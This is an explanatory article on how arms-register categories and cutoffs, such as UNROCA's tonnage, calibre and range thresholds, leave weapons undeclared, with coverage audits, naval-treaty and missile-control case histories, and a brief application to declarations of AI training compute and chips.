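# Category definitions and size cutoffs in arms registers and AI declarations: what they leave out and how to write them

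## What an arms register asks states to declare

An arms register is a standing system in which states declare weapons, or transfers of weapons, in agreed categories. It is meant to let governments notice a military build-up while there is still time to ask about it. Each category has a definition, which usually includes a cutoff, meaning the size, calibre, range or performance value at which an item begins to count. Some definitions also have exclusions, which leave out items by type, owner, place or origin, whatever their size. A weapon outside the definitions stays off the register even if every government reports honestly.

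The main global example is the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms (UNROCA), a voluntary annual register that the UN General Assembly set up in December 1991, soon after the Gulf War. According to the ATT Baseline Assessment Project's *Annual Report Guidance Booklet*, a manual for officials who report under the Arms Trade Treaty, governments had just discovered how many weapons Saddam Hussein had received before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Malta had already proposed in 1965 that the UN look into publishing arms transfers, but the proposal lost by 19 votes to 18, with 39 abstentions. According to a review by the United Nations (2016), the Register's objective is to prevent "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms" and so to build confidence and ease tensions between states.

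UNROCA had a recent model in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990 to cap their battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. CFE parties had to exchange detailed data on the weapons they held and accept inspections, but UNROCA has neither caps nor inspections.

### Transfers and holdings

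Transfers are the weapons a state imports or exports in a year; holdings are the weapons it has. The General Assembly requests data on the previous calendar year's transfers by 31 May each year, but only invites states to add their holdings and what they bought from their own industry. Chalmers and Greene explain in *Developing the UN Register* that the Register began with transfers in the expectation that states would later extend it to national production and holdings. States never did so, and the latest wording, from December 2025, still calls only on those "in a position to do so" to supply such data "voluntarily", according to *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which administers the Register. A country that builds all its own tanks and sells none abroad can therefore fully meet the request for data on tanks by declaring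 zero transfers.

For each category, a return must give only the trading partner and the number of items. Describing the items in the remarks column is optional. UNODA's *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023), the Spanish edition of a guide for national reporting officers, gives the example of an imaginary State F that exports six launchers and 500 missiles to State K. State F may list the two separately and name the models, but UNODA confirms that entering only the total, 506, also meets the requirement. That return would not show how many of the 506 items are launchers or that the missiles have a range of 180 km.

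Real returns can give just as little detail. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has published a United States return that lists military holdings of 6,169 battle tanks and 17,420 armoured combat vehicles without naming the types. The same document does give model names for exported missiles.

### The current categories

UNROCA has seven categories of major weapons. Since 2016, a "seven plus one" formula has also covered small arms and light weapons. States may still report on the seven alone, although UNODA discourages it. The table summarizes the definitions in UNODA's 2023 guide, with the drone wording checked against UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems*.

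| Category | What counts | Cutoff | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | Self-propelled armoured fighting vehicles with high cross-country mobility, a high level of self-protection and a high-velocity, direct-fire main gun | 16.5 tonnes unladen weight and a 75 mm gun | None |
| II. Armoured combat vehicles | Self-propelled vehicles with armour and cross-country capability that carry infantry or mount a weapon | A squad of four, or a 12.5 mm weapon, or any missile launcher | None |
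| III. Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers that hit surface targets mainly by indirect fire | 75 mm calibre | None |
| IV. Combat aircraft and combat drones | (a) Crewed fixed-wing aircraft designed, equipped or modified to attack targets, including versions for electronic warfare, suppression of air defences or reconnaissance; (b) uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft designed, equipped or modified to attack targets | None | Aircraft mainly for training, unless fitted for attack |
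| V. Attack helicopters and rotary-wing combat drones | (a) Crewed helicopters with weapons and a fire-control and aiming system for them, including reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions; (b) uncrewed rotary-wing aircraft with weapons and an integrated system of the same kind | None | None |
| VI. Warships | Vessels and submarines with arms and equipment for military use | 500 tonnes displacement; below that, missiles or torpedoes with a 25 km range | None |
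| VII. Missiles and launchers | (a) Rockets, ballistic and cruise missiles, drones with the characteristics of missiles, and purpose-built launchers; (b) portable air-defence systems | (a) 25 km range; (b) none | (a) Land-based surface-to-air missiles; launchers that form part of an item in categories I to VI |
| Plus one: small arms and light weapons | Portable lethal weapons that fire a projectile by explosive action | Mortars: under 75 mm | Antiques and their replicas |

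These definitions change over time. A group of governmental experts, appointed by states, reviews the Register about every three years and agrees changes by consensus. It lowered the artillery cutoff from 100 mm in 2003 and has since added armed drones. In December 2025 the General Assembly decided to adapt the scope again, in line with a 2025 report of the Secretary-General. UNODA's public page listed the same headings in early 2026, but anyone who copies a definition into a new text should check it against the Secretary-General's report.

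Some equipment that misses the cutoff for one category falls into another. A tank must meet every condition in category I, so a 15-tonne armoured vehicle with a 105 mm gun is too light to count as one, but it still belongs in category II, where a 12.5 mm weapon is enough. Mortars of 75 mm and more count as artillery, and smaller ones count as light weapons for the states that report light weapons. Other equipment has no second category. The definition of crewed combat aircraft includes reconnaissance versions, but the definition of drones does not, so a surveillance drone without weapons appears nowhere on the form. A small armed quadcopter without an integrated aiming system is also left out, unless it has the range and warhead to count as a missile.

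### Four places where an item can drop out

Category VII(a), missiles and launchers, shows how a weapon can leave the count at four separate points in the rules.

The missile category in the UN Register of Conventional Arms covers rockets and missiles that can carry a warhead or another weapon, along with launchers designed or modified for them. A drone that flies 300 km with only a camera aboard does not qualify. Neither does a crate of rocket motors, because the register records only complete equipment. A complete missile in kit form does count, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asks states to mark it as a kit.

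A weapon can fall short of the register's cutoff, which for missiles is a range of 25 km. UNODA gives the example of a state that transfers a 210 mm multiple rocket launcher with 30 rockets. The launcher belongs in category III, and the rockets belong in category VII because their range is 30 km. If their range were only 20 km, the state would declare the launcher but not the rockets.

Category VII(a) excludes surface-to-air missiles whatever their range, which UNODA interprets to mean missiles on fixed land sites or on wheeled or tracked launchers. Missiles for ships still count, even when the same missile would be excluded if an army bought it for a truck. Portable air-defence systems have had their own line since 2003, so the form oddly covers a missile one soldier can carry but not a long-range air-defence battery.

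Finally, a register needs a rule on whose items count. A transfer under UNROCA involves a change of title and control, and both parties must be UN member states. Missiles that a government ships to its own forces abroad or stores temporarily on an ally's territory do not count. If it later hands them to the host country, both governments should report a transfer, even though the missiles do not cross a border at that point. Deliveries to armed groups are also excluded, as is anything a state makes for itself. A rule of this sort caused a serious dispute under the CFE Treaty.

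An invented example combines the four. In one year a state imports 12 anti-ship missiles with a range of 100 km, 40 rockets with a range of 20 km and 60 surface-to-air missiles for truck-mounted launchers. Its own factories deliver 200 cruise missiles, and it moves 30 older ones to a base overseas. Its complete and truthful entry under category VII(a) is 12, and the other 330 rockets and missiles do not appear anywhere on the form.

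### Gaps in the rules and gaps in the reporting

The missing 330 are an example of concealment by definition, in which items stay undeclared because the rules do not require anyone to declare them. The term does not imply that the state made a false statement or, without other evidence, that it meant to hide anything, and the state in this example may never have considered the wording.

In a false declaration, the rules cover the item but the figure is wrong. Unlike a gap in the definitions, this can come to light when someone compares a return with other records. The errors found this way often look more like poor record-keeping than deceit. *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, by Pieter and Siemon Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the US return for 2022 with other public reports.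 The United States declared 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries, but the other reports showed at least 17 more: 12 to Qatar, four to South Korea and one to India. Category IV already covered these aircraft, so redrafting it would not have corrected the return.

Better definitions also cannot help when a state files no return. Saudi Arabia, one of the ten largest arms importers, has never reported to UNROCA, and Egypt has reported only once, for 1992. Russia, then the second-largest exporter, filed no return for 2022.

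More than 110 states reported to UNROCA each year in the early 2000s, but only 41 did in 2021. Participation has since partly recovered, with UNODA counting 71 returns in 2024 and 75 in 2025. An earlier UNODA count gave 65 for 2024, probably because some returns came in late. Far fewer states complete the optional parts of the form. Of the 70 states that reported for 2022, Wezeman and Wezeman found that 12 gave data on holdings and four gave data on national production. For most countries, UNROCA therefore provides a partial record of arms imports and exports and almost no information about the weapons they already hold.

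Much of the decline in reporting since the early 2000s is among states with nothing to declare. They can file a "nil" return so that other governments don't mistake a figure of zero for a failure to report. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* reports that nil returns fell from 59 percent of submissions in 2000–2003 to 10 percent for 2020, and gives a shortage of staff to compile the data as one reason. A state can now file a rolling nil return that stays valid for three years.

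Low participation reduces the totals less than one would expect from these numbers, because most large exporters report regularly and their returns also identify the importers. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the global arms trade by volume. However, its 2023 guide describes the estimate as a share of transfers within the seven categories, which would exclude any arms the categories leave out.

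### What an AI declaration would count

Proposals for international agreements on AI include similar declarations, which rely on a few technical terms. An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of calculations in parallel. Developers link thousands of these chips into computing clusters to train models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A large model has billions of parameters or more. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so compute is a rough early sign of what a developer will be able to build. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy in secret, but inspectors can count the chips used to train it, because they are physical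 goods that come from a small number of manufacturers and use a lot of electricity.

Whoever drafts such a declaration must make the same four decisions as the drafters of category VII: what counts as an AI chip, how much computing power a chip or cluster must have to be counted, which uses to exempt, and whether the home state or the host state declares chips that a company owns in a foreign data centre.

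## Measuring how much the categories leave out

Those four decisions determine a register's coverage, which is the share of all relevant items that its categories require states to declare. To calculate it, an auditor gives every item a weight and then divides:

coverage = (summed weight of the items inside the categories) ÷ (summed weight of all relevant items)

If every item has a weight of 1, the result is coverage by number. The auditor can also weight items by tonnage, price or a score for military capability, which can change the result a great deal. For example, a navy might have ten patrol boats of 100 tonnes that cost £10 million each, two frigates of 5,000 tonnes that cost £500 million each, and one tanker of 30,000 tonnes that cost £200 million. A category for armed ships above 500 tonnes covers only the frigates.

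| Weight | Inside the category | Whole navy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 ships | 13 ships | 15% |
| Tonnage | 10,000 tonnes | 41,000 tonnes | 24% |
| Price | £1,000 million | £1,300 million | 77% |

Counting items works well when they are similar. Tonnage suits ships, although it gives more weight to bulky ones. Price reflects how advanced a weapon is, but governments often keep prices secret, and some cheap weapons are very dangerous. A capability score comes closest to measuring the threat that worries a neighbouring state, but someone has to invent the scores. It is safer to publish coverage under at least two of these weights than to rely on one.

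Coverage by number also becomes almost meaningless when an auditor pools different categories. In UNROCA's first year, missiles and launchers made up 67,838 of the 73,215 items that governments declared, and 50,328 of those were rockets that Brazil sold to Saudi Arabia. The UK's return for 2025 is even more lopsided. Litnarovych reports in *Tanks, Missiles, and 184,000 Drones. Here's What's Inside Britain's Huge Ukraine Arsenal* that the UK declared six T-72 tanks and 172,350 small rotor-driven strike drones sent to Ukraine. Any pooled percentage for that year would in effect be a percentage for drones, so an auditor should calculate coverage separately for each category.

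The denominator is harder to determine than the numerator. Which items are "relevant" depends on the register's purpose, and the auditor needs a list of them from a source other than the states' returns.

### SIPRI's comparison for 1992

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps such a list, a database of transfers of major weapons since 1950 compiled from public sources. In *Arms Watch*, Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf (1993) used SIPRI's entries for 1992 to check the first UNROCA returns.

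SIPRI had more than 800 entries and UNROCA had only 192. The ratio between them, less than a quarter, does not measure how much of the trade UNROCA caught, because SIPRI also listed orders that suppliers had not yet begun to deliver, weapons that buyers built under licence, and types of equipment that UNROCA did not cover. Laurance and colleagues found 418 SIPRI entries for weapons within UNROCA's seven categories. After they removed 78 for licensed production and 197 with no deliveries in 1992, 143 remained, which is fewer than UNROCA had.

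They then asked what share of the items in SIPRI's wider database met the UNROCA definitions.

| Items in SIPRI's database for 1992 | Share that met UNROCA definitions | What fell outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 100% | Nothing |
| Large-calibre artillery | 100% | Nothing |
| Armoured vehicles | Over 99% | A few support vehicles, such as six Dutch recovery vehicles |
| Aircraft | 75% | Types for support roles |
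| Ships | 45% | Ships that did not meet the definition of a warship |
| Helicopters | 42% | Types for support roles |
| Missiles and launchers | Just under 10% | Surface-to-air missiles, and missiles with too short a range, including all anti-tank missiles |
| Radars | 0% | Everything |

The high figures for land weapons are limited evidence that the categories leave little out. The 100 percent score for artillery mainly reflects how similar SIPRI's category was to UNROCA's. SIPRI also had trouble tracking land weapons. It knew of 618 armoured combat vehicles and 564 artillery pieces, whereas governments declared 1,625 and 1,676. Its database left out unguided rockets, so the Brazilian rockets do not affect the 10 percent for missiles. The percentages therefore cover only the weapons SIPRI knew about and chose to record, and the true share could be higher or lower.

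The low figures are more informative, because they show whole types of equipment that SIPRI considered major weapons but UNROCA's categories left out. Laurance and colleagues name ground-to-air missiles and aerial refuelling aircraft as potentially destabilizing arms that no category included.

The comparison also measures only what states bought and sold in 1992, which may differ greatly from what they own. SIPRI counted only 14 ships that met the warship definition, so one order for a few patrol boats could have noticeably changed the 45 percent figure. The definitions have also changed since then, and the share of missiles that meet them is probably higher now that portable air-defence missiles have their own line.

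These percentages are also based on the number of items, and measuring by value gives a different result. India ranked first among developing countries in SIPRI's table of arms imports by value, but India and its suppliers declared few items to UNROCA, mainly because India built most of the weapons itself under licence.

People can easily confuse coverage with participation, which is the share of the trade that belongs to states that file a return. By SIPRI's figures, the exporters that reported for 1992 made 98 percent of major arms exports by value. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, supports UNODA's 90 percent estimate with similar reasoning: nine of the ten largest exporters filed a return, and those nine supplied 86 percent of all major arms exports in 2013–17. These percentages don't measure how much of each exporter's trade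 the categories cover. In 1992, nine in ten of the missiles and launchers that SIPRI recorded were outside the definitions, even though participation by exporters was almost complete.

### A worked audit of British ships and aircraft

An audit of holdings requires a state that publishes both a detailed return and a full inventory, as the United Kingdom does. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* for 2024 includes British holdings by type. The Ministry of Defence's *UK armed forces equipment and formations 2025* (2025) gives official totals for 1 April 2025, and Forces News' *Numbering off* (2026) breaks down the inventory of April 2026 by model. The dates don't quite match, so the results below are accurate to within a few percentage points.

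The auditor first has to correct the return, because the UK declares more than the definitions cover. It lists 54 ships under category VI but marks 15 of them "Not Warships", explaining that it keeps them for consistency. Its 174 attack helicopters include 13 Apaches that had already left service. It also enters 176 howitzers, light guns and rocket launchers as armoured combat vehicles, probably by mistake, which leaves only 360 pieces in the artillery category. Wezeman found similar problems in about a quarter of the lines in the 2017 returns, which described items that were outside the definitions or not for military use, or contained mistakes in the numbers.

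**Ships.** The return leaves out the Royal Navy's submarines, of which there were nine in April 2025, and its inshore patrol boats, of which Forces News lists 18. Adding both to the 54 declared ships gives 81, close to the Ministry of Defence's total of 79 for April 2025. The tonnages in the table are rounded estimates based on each class's published full-load displacement, or submerged displacement for submarines.

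| Group | Vessels | Tonnes | Inside category VI? | In the UK return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers, destroyers, frigates and other surface warships | 39 | 330,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Submarines | 9 | 100,000 | Yes | No |
| Tankers, supply ships, auxiliary landing ships, survey ships and others marked "Not Warships" | 15 | 355,000 | No | Yes |
| Inshore patrol boats | 18 | 1,000 | No | No |
| Total | 81 | 786,000 | | |

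On the UK's reading of the definition, category VI covers 48 of the 81 vessels, or 59 percent by number, and about 55 percent by tonnage. The two figures are close only because the vessels left out include both small and large ones. The patrol boats are 22 percent of the vessels and almost none of the tonnage. The 13 ships of the Royal Fleet Auxiliary, the civilian-crewed service that supplies the navy, are 16 percent of the vessels and more than 40 percent of the tonnage. Nine of them displace about 244,000 tonnes in total, one and a half times as much as the navy's two aircraft carriers. Coverage by price would be much higher than 55 percent, because warships cost far more per tonne than tankers.

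The UK's actual declaration gives different figures, covering 67 percent of the vessels and 87 percent of the tonnage. It includes 15 ships that the UK believes it need not declare and omits nine submarines that the category plainly covers. The missing submarines are a gap in the reporting of holdings, which is optional. An auditor who only compared the declaration with the inventory would have wrongly concluded that the definition leaves out the submarines and covers the 15 ships.

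The result also depends heavily on how a government interprets Category VI, which covers vessels "armed and equipped for military use". Some auxiliary ships carry guns for self-defence. A government that counted all 13 would raise coverage from 55 to about 98 percent of tonnage without changing the definition.

The UK declared 175 combat aircraft: 137 Typhoons, 29 F-35Bs and nine Poseidon maritime patrol aircraft. The Ministry of Defence counted 504 fixed-wing aircraft in April 2025, so the declaration covered 35 percent of them. The ministry's *UK armed forces equipment and formations 2024* (2025) gives 556 for April 2024, which would lower the share to 31 percent.

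The inventory for April 2026 shows what the other two-thirds are.

| Role | Aircraft in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as combat aircraft | Typhoon, F-35, Poseidon | 180 |
| Training | Tutor, Viking, Hawk, Prefect, Texan, Phenom, Avenger | 270 |
| Transport | A400M, C-17, Envoy | 32 |
| Refuelling and transport | Voyager | 14 |
| Surveillance and intelligence | Shadow, Airseeker | 11 |
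| Total | | 507 |

More than half of the inventory consists of training aircraft, including 81 Viking gliders, which few people would want a register of major weapons to list. If the auditor excludes training aircraft as irrelevant, coverage by number rises from 36 to 76 percent. By weight, using the manufacturers' maximum take-off figures, the 180 combat aircraft make up roughly a third of the total with or without the trainers, because the 44 large transports and tankers outweigh all the combat aircraft combined.

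The 161 declared helicopters still in service at the end of 2024 equal 58 percent of the April 2025 total of 276. That share may overstate what the category covers, because the UK includes 25 Merlin Mk4s, which mainly carry troops. The largest uncounted group is the fleet of 50 Chinook transport helicopters. The UK also declared 13 armed Reaper and Protector drones, or 7 percent of its 180 uncrewed aircraft. Most of the rest are for surveillance.

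The form covers combat aircraft and warships but omits most of the refuelling, transport, supply and surveillance equipment that lets them travel far, stay out for long and find their targets. It also omits most ground-based air defence, including its radars. These omissions can hide changes in military strength. If the UK doubled its fleet of 14 Voyager refuelling aircraft, its fighters could fly more long-range missions, but its entry for combat aircraft would still be 175.

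Even an official inventory leaves things out. The Ministry of Defence's *Background Quality Report UK armed forces equipment and formations 2026* (2026) explains that the statistics exclude simple drones that weigh less than 25 kg and fly no further than two kilometres. The 7 percent coverage for drones is therefore a share of only the larger and more complex ones, and nobody outside the ministry can calculate the share of all British military drones from these figures. Outsiders cannot calculate any share for missiles, because the UK gave no missile holdings for 2024. Wezeman found that it had withheld the 2017 holdings on grounds of national security. He suggests that governments are reluctant to disclose missile holdings because missiles are ammunition, and ammunition stocks can reveal more about a country's ability to fight a war than the number of its tanks or ships.

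### Detail lost inside a category

Even when a category has 100 percent coverage, readers may not learn which weapons were transferred, because a return does not have to name models. In 1992 the United States declared that it had exported 192 armoured combat vehicles to Saudi Arabia, without naming the types. SIPRI had separate entries for two types: the M-113A2, a lightly armed personnel carrier based on a design from around 1960, and the M-2 Bradley, which has a 25 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles.

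The auditor can estimate how much this matters by giving the types different weights. Suppose an M-113 counts for one point and a Bradley for three, a ratio invented for this example. If the shipment included at least one of each, its total strength could range from 194 points (one Bradley and 191 M-113s) to 574 points (191 Bradleys and one M-113). Every vehicle is on the register, but a neighbour who reads the return cannot tell whether the shipment was the weakest possible mix or one nearly three times as strong.

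The problem is worst for missiles, where cheap rockets and long-range guided weapons are counted together. The United States declared exports of 1,212 items in this category to Bahrain and 1,164 to Turkey. Laurance and colleagues concluded that the Bahraini shipment was mainly artillery rockets, since Bahrain needed no more than a handful of long-range guided missiles. They could not tell which type Turkey had received, because it could plausibly have bought either.

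A few words in the remarks column are enough to solve this problem. The UK declared importing 6,888 missiles and launchers from Germany, an entry that could have covered many kinds of weapon, but Germany identified them all as M26 rockets for a multiple rocket launcher. In that first year, 31 countries added details of this kind.

Counts of tanks alone also leave out differences between generations. In its return for 2024, the UK declared exports of five tanks to Ukraine and one to Australia. According to the UK's descriptions, Ukraine's were Challenger 2s for its armed forces, and Australia's was a Second World War Cromwell for public display.

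A model name still does not show whether a weapon works. The UK declared 213 Challenger 2 tanks for 2024. Army Technology's *Don't get your hopes up, the British Army doesn't have 288 tanks* points out that a later government list gave 288, and that officials had told a parliamentary committee in 2023 that only 157 were operational. The British Army takes parts from some tanks to keep others running, so a tank can stay in the inventory long after it has stopped being usable. All three figures could be accurate counts of slightly different things. The definition of a battle tank sets precise cutoffs for weight and gun calibre but does not specify which count a state should report.

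## Setting a calibre, tonnage or range cutoff

A cutoff makes a register easier to apply, because an official can look up a ship's tonnage and know whether to declare it. It can also change what states build. If exceeding the cutoff could break a treaty, lead to a refused export licence or prompt awkward questions from a neighbouring state, a designer can weigh that risk against the capability the weapon would lose by staying below the cutoff.

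Suppose a register covers warships of 500 tonnes and above, and a navy would pay £5 million to avoid declaring a new patrol ship. Each tonne it removes from the design makes the ship £50,000 less useful. The navy will give up as many as 100 tonnes to stay off the register, so it will shrink a ship planned at 500 to 600 tonnes to just under 500, but will leave a 700-tonne design unchanged. If avoiding the declaration is worth only £250,000, the navy will give up no more than five tonnes. This hypothetical example shows why designs may cluster just below a cutoff. Auditors can test for such clustering statistically.

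Designers have responded to cutoffs mainly by building just below them, splitting one large item into several small ones, understating the measured value, or building below the cutoff and leaving room for a later upgrade.

The best-documented cases of states designing weapons to stay under a cutoff come from agreements that limited or controlled arms, where the incentives were much stronger than in a voluntary register. Building too large a ship broke the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, and missile export controls can stop a sale, whereas UNROCA only requests a report after delivery. A government that wants to keep a purchase quiet can leave it off the return, which is much easier than redesigning a ship. There is no well-known case of a state designing a weapon to stay off UNROCA.

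### Cruisers at 10,000 tons

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a naval treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. Its text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives one aim as to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament". Each country accepted a cap on the total tonnage of its capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of its fleet. Apart from aircraft carriers, any warship of more than 10,000 tons, or with guns larger than 8 inches (203 mm), counted as a capital ship. Below both cutoffs, a navy could build as many ships as it liked. (The treaties used long tons, which are 1.6 percent heavier than tonnes.)

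All five navies soon built cruisers close to both limits. Many British cruisers of the First World War had displaced about 4,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. The Kent class, which Britain began building in 1924, came to just under 10,000 tons with eight 8-inch guns. The American cruiser Pensacola carried ten, and its designers were so careful to save weight that it came out about 900 tons under the limit. Designers fitted large guns and powerful engines into 10,000 tons mostly by cutting armour, and critics called some of the early ships "tinclads".

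The treaty made many cruiser designs larger, because no navy wanted a 6,000-ton cruiser when its rivals could build to 10,000. A register would probably not have this effect, since it allows ships of any size. But it could still give a navy a reason to shrink a planned ship that was slightly over the cutoff.

### Understating a ship's weight

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything aboard. It changes whenever the crew loads fuel or fires ammunition, so a tonnage cutoff is ambiguous unless the drafters specify what the ship is carrying. The Washington negotiators chose "standard displacement", the displacement of a ship ready for sea with its crew, weapons, ammunition, food and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers.

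The history blog Naval Gazing (2018) describes this definition as a useful compromise between countries such as the United States and Italy. American ships had to cross the Pacific and needed much more fuel than Italian ships in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, the Americans would have had less weight left for guns and armour.

The compromise also made the figure harder to check, because ships carry fuel at sea. A Kent-class cruiser displaced about 13,500 tons fully loaded. A foreign observer who estimated its weight from how low it sat in the water would have had to subtract more than 3,000 tons of fuel to tell whether it met the limit.

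The treaty provided for no inspectors, and some governments understated their ships' tonnage. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced more than 11,000. Britain found evidence of the excess in 1936 only because one of the cruisers, the Gorizia, needed repairs at the British dockyard in Gibraltar.

The naval treaty that the same countries signed in London in 1930 kept the 1922 definition for surface ships. For submarines, the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives a different definition that also leaves out lubricating oil and fresh water, so drinking water counted toward the tonnage of a destroyer but not of a submarine.

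UNROCA's warship category uses the term "standard displacement" without defining it. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, takes it to mean the weight of the vessel plus its payload. That leaves unclear whether fuel counts as payload, which could determine whether a boat that weighs 480 tonnes empty and carries 50 tonnes of fuel meets the cutoff. A drafter can avoid this problem by stating in the definition what the vessel is carrying when its weight is measured.

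### Splitting a destroyer into torpedo boats

The 1922 treaty had left the number of cruisers unlimited. The 1930 treaty capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that Britain, the United States and Japan could each have. A navy can't get around a cap on total tonnage by building two small destroyers instead of one large one, because both count toward the total. But the treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever weapons they carried, and Japan designed its Chidori-class torpedo boats to fit the exemption.

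| | One Fubuki-class destroyer | Two Chidori-class torpedo boats |
|---|---|---|
| Official displacement | About 1,700 tons | About 1,070 tons |
| 127 mm guns | 6 | 6 |
| Torpedo tubes | 9 | 8 |
| Tons counted against Japan's limit | About 1,700 | 0 |

The torpedo boats were slower than the destroyer and fired smaller torpedoes, so two of them could not fully replace it. But they did not count toward the 105,500 tons of destroyers that Japan was allowed.

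They were also dangerously top-heavy. On 12 March 1934 one of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in rough seas near the port of Sasebo, less than three weeks after it entered service. About 100 of its 113 crew died. The designers had kept the hull small to stay below the cutoff, and they hadn't realized how unstable the boats would be. Investigators found that they had put too much weight too high on the hull. The navy then fitted the class with lighter guns and half as many torpedo tubes, and it completed only four of the 20 boats it had planned.

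Splitting a sale to stay below a cutoff is easier when the cutoff applies to each transaction. US law requires the government to notify Congress of large arms sales, and for most countries the cutoff is $14 million for major equipment and $50 million for other military goods and services. In 2020 the State Department's inspector general counted 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that had fallen below the cutoffs since January 2017. They were worth an estimated $11.2 billion, an average of about $2.7 million each. A large total can therefore build up below a cutoff that officials apply to one sale at a time. This does not prove that anyone divided a sale to avoid notifying Congress, since armed forces place many small orders for parts and ammunition.

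UNROCA is better protected against this kind of splitting because it uses annual totals. A state that exports 100 tanks in ten shipments still has to report 100 tanks.

### Leaving room for larger guns

The 1930 treaty divided cruisers into two groups, depending on whether their guns were larger than 6.1 inches (155 mm). Japan had already used its full allowance of 108,400 tons for cruisers with larger guns, but it could still add about 51,000 tons of cruisers with smaller guns. It divided this tonnage among six planned ships and declared four of them, the Mogami class, at 8,500 tons each.

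Each Mogami had fifteen 155 mm guns, the largest size the rule allowed. The designers also made the gun mountings suitable for 8-inch turrets. The naval treaties expired at the end of 1936, so the navy broke no treaty when it replaced the fifteen guns on each ship with ten 8-inch ones in 1939 and 1940. Japan gained four heavy cruisers this way without building new hulls.

But the declared weight was false. The designers had planned for about 9,500 tons from the start. After the Tomozuru disaster and storm damage to other ships, the navy strengthened the class, and the finished ships displaced more than 11,000 tons. Naval Gazing calls them "probably the most egregious violators" of the tonnage limit.

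If a state imports a lightly armed ship and later fits larger weapons at home, a register that records only transfers would not show the upgrade, and UNROCA has no line for it. An annual declaration of holdings could show it if the form included the ship's current weapons. A drafter could also ask for the largest gun that a ship's mountings can take, although few navies would want to disclose this.

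### Missiles advertised at 280 to 290 km

Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 as an informal arrangement, and it now has 35 members. The members have agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The founders chose 500 kg because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much. Members decide case by case on exports of missiles that can fly 300 km only with a lighter payload.

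Several manufacturers sell missiles that fall just short of these figures. Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of a ballistic missile, with a range of 280 km and a 480 kg warhead, 7 percent and 4 percent below the cutoffs. Turkey's Khan has the same range and a 470 kg warhead. BrahMos Aerospace, an Indian-Russian company, long advertised its cruise missile at 290 km with a warhead of 200 to 300 kg. The warhead was already well below 500 kg, but the shorter range also kept the missile out of the group that members review case by case. Nvidia later responded similarly to US export controls, designing slower AI chips for China.

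Several manufacturers with different designs have arrived at ranges close to 280 km, while their own governments use versions that fly further. This makes the number less likely to be a coincidence than it would be for a single missile. Russia's forces have an Iskander with a range of about 500 km. India joined the regime in June 2016, and by March 2017 it had tested a BrahMos at more than 400 km. The speed of the change suggests the design already had room for a longer range.

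This response is partly a success for an export control, because foreign buyers get missiles with a shorter range. But a register loses information, because a neighbour would still face a missile that can fly 280 km and the missile would no longer appear on the form.

Range is also easy to understate, because it depends on the fuel, the payload and the flight path. Under the regime's rules, members should therefore assess the greatest distance a missile could fly with full tanks on its best trajectory, and ignore limits that come only from software or radio links. They should also consider whether a user could reduce the payload to gain range. For example, a missile that carries 600 kg over 280 km might carry 500 kg over 320 km, which would exceed the regime's cutoff. UNROCA's definition specifies a range of at least 25 km but gives no test conditions, so it would benefit from similar rules.

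Inspectors in Iraq supplemented a range limit with a diameter limit. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having missiles with a range of more than 150 km. In 1994 the head of the inspection body told Iraq to keep its missiles less than 600 mm wide, since a wider missile can hold more fuel and is easier to develop into a longer-range one. Iraq later built the Al Samoud 2 with a diameter of 760 mm and flew it as far as 183 km in tests. Iraqi officials said that the test missiles had overshot because they lacked guidance systems. Outside experts concluded in February 2003 that the design could exceed 150 km, and the inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. A diameter limit is easier to enforce than a range limit because an inspector can check it with a tape measure instead of a test flight.

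### What lies just below UNROCA's cutoffs

The importance of a cutoff depends on what lies just below it and whether another part of the form covers those items.

| Cutoff | Items just below | Covered elsewhere on the form? |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 tonnes for tanks | Light tanks | Yes, as armoured combat vehicles |
| 75 mm for artillery | 60 mm mortars and 73 mm recoilless guns | Yes, if the state reports light weapons |
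| 75 mm for artillery | 70 mm rocket launchers on unarmoured trucks | No |
| 25 km for missiles and rockets | Standard 122 mm Grad rockets, with a range of about 20 km | No, although the launcher counts as artillery |
| 500 tonnes for warships | Patrol boats, midget submarines and armed drone boats | Only if they can launch a missile or torpedo with a range of 25 km |

The weight cutoff for tanks does little harm, since lighter tanks still count as armoured combat vehicles. Government experts considered removing it in the 2016 United Nations review but left it in place.

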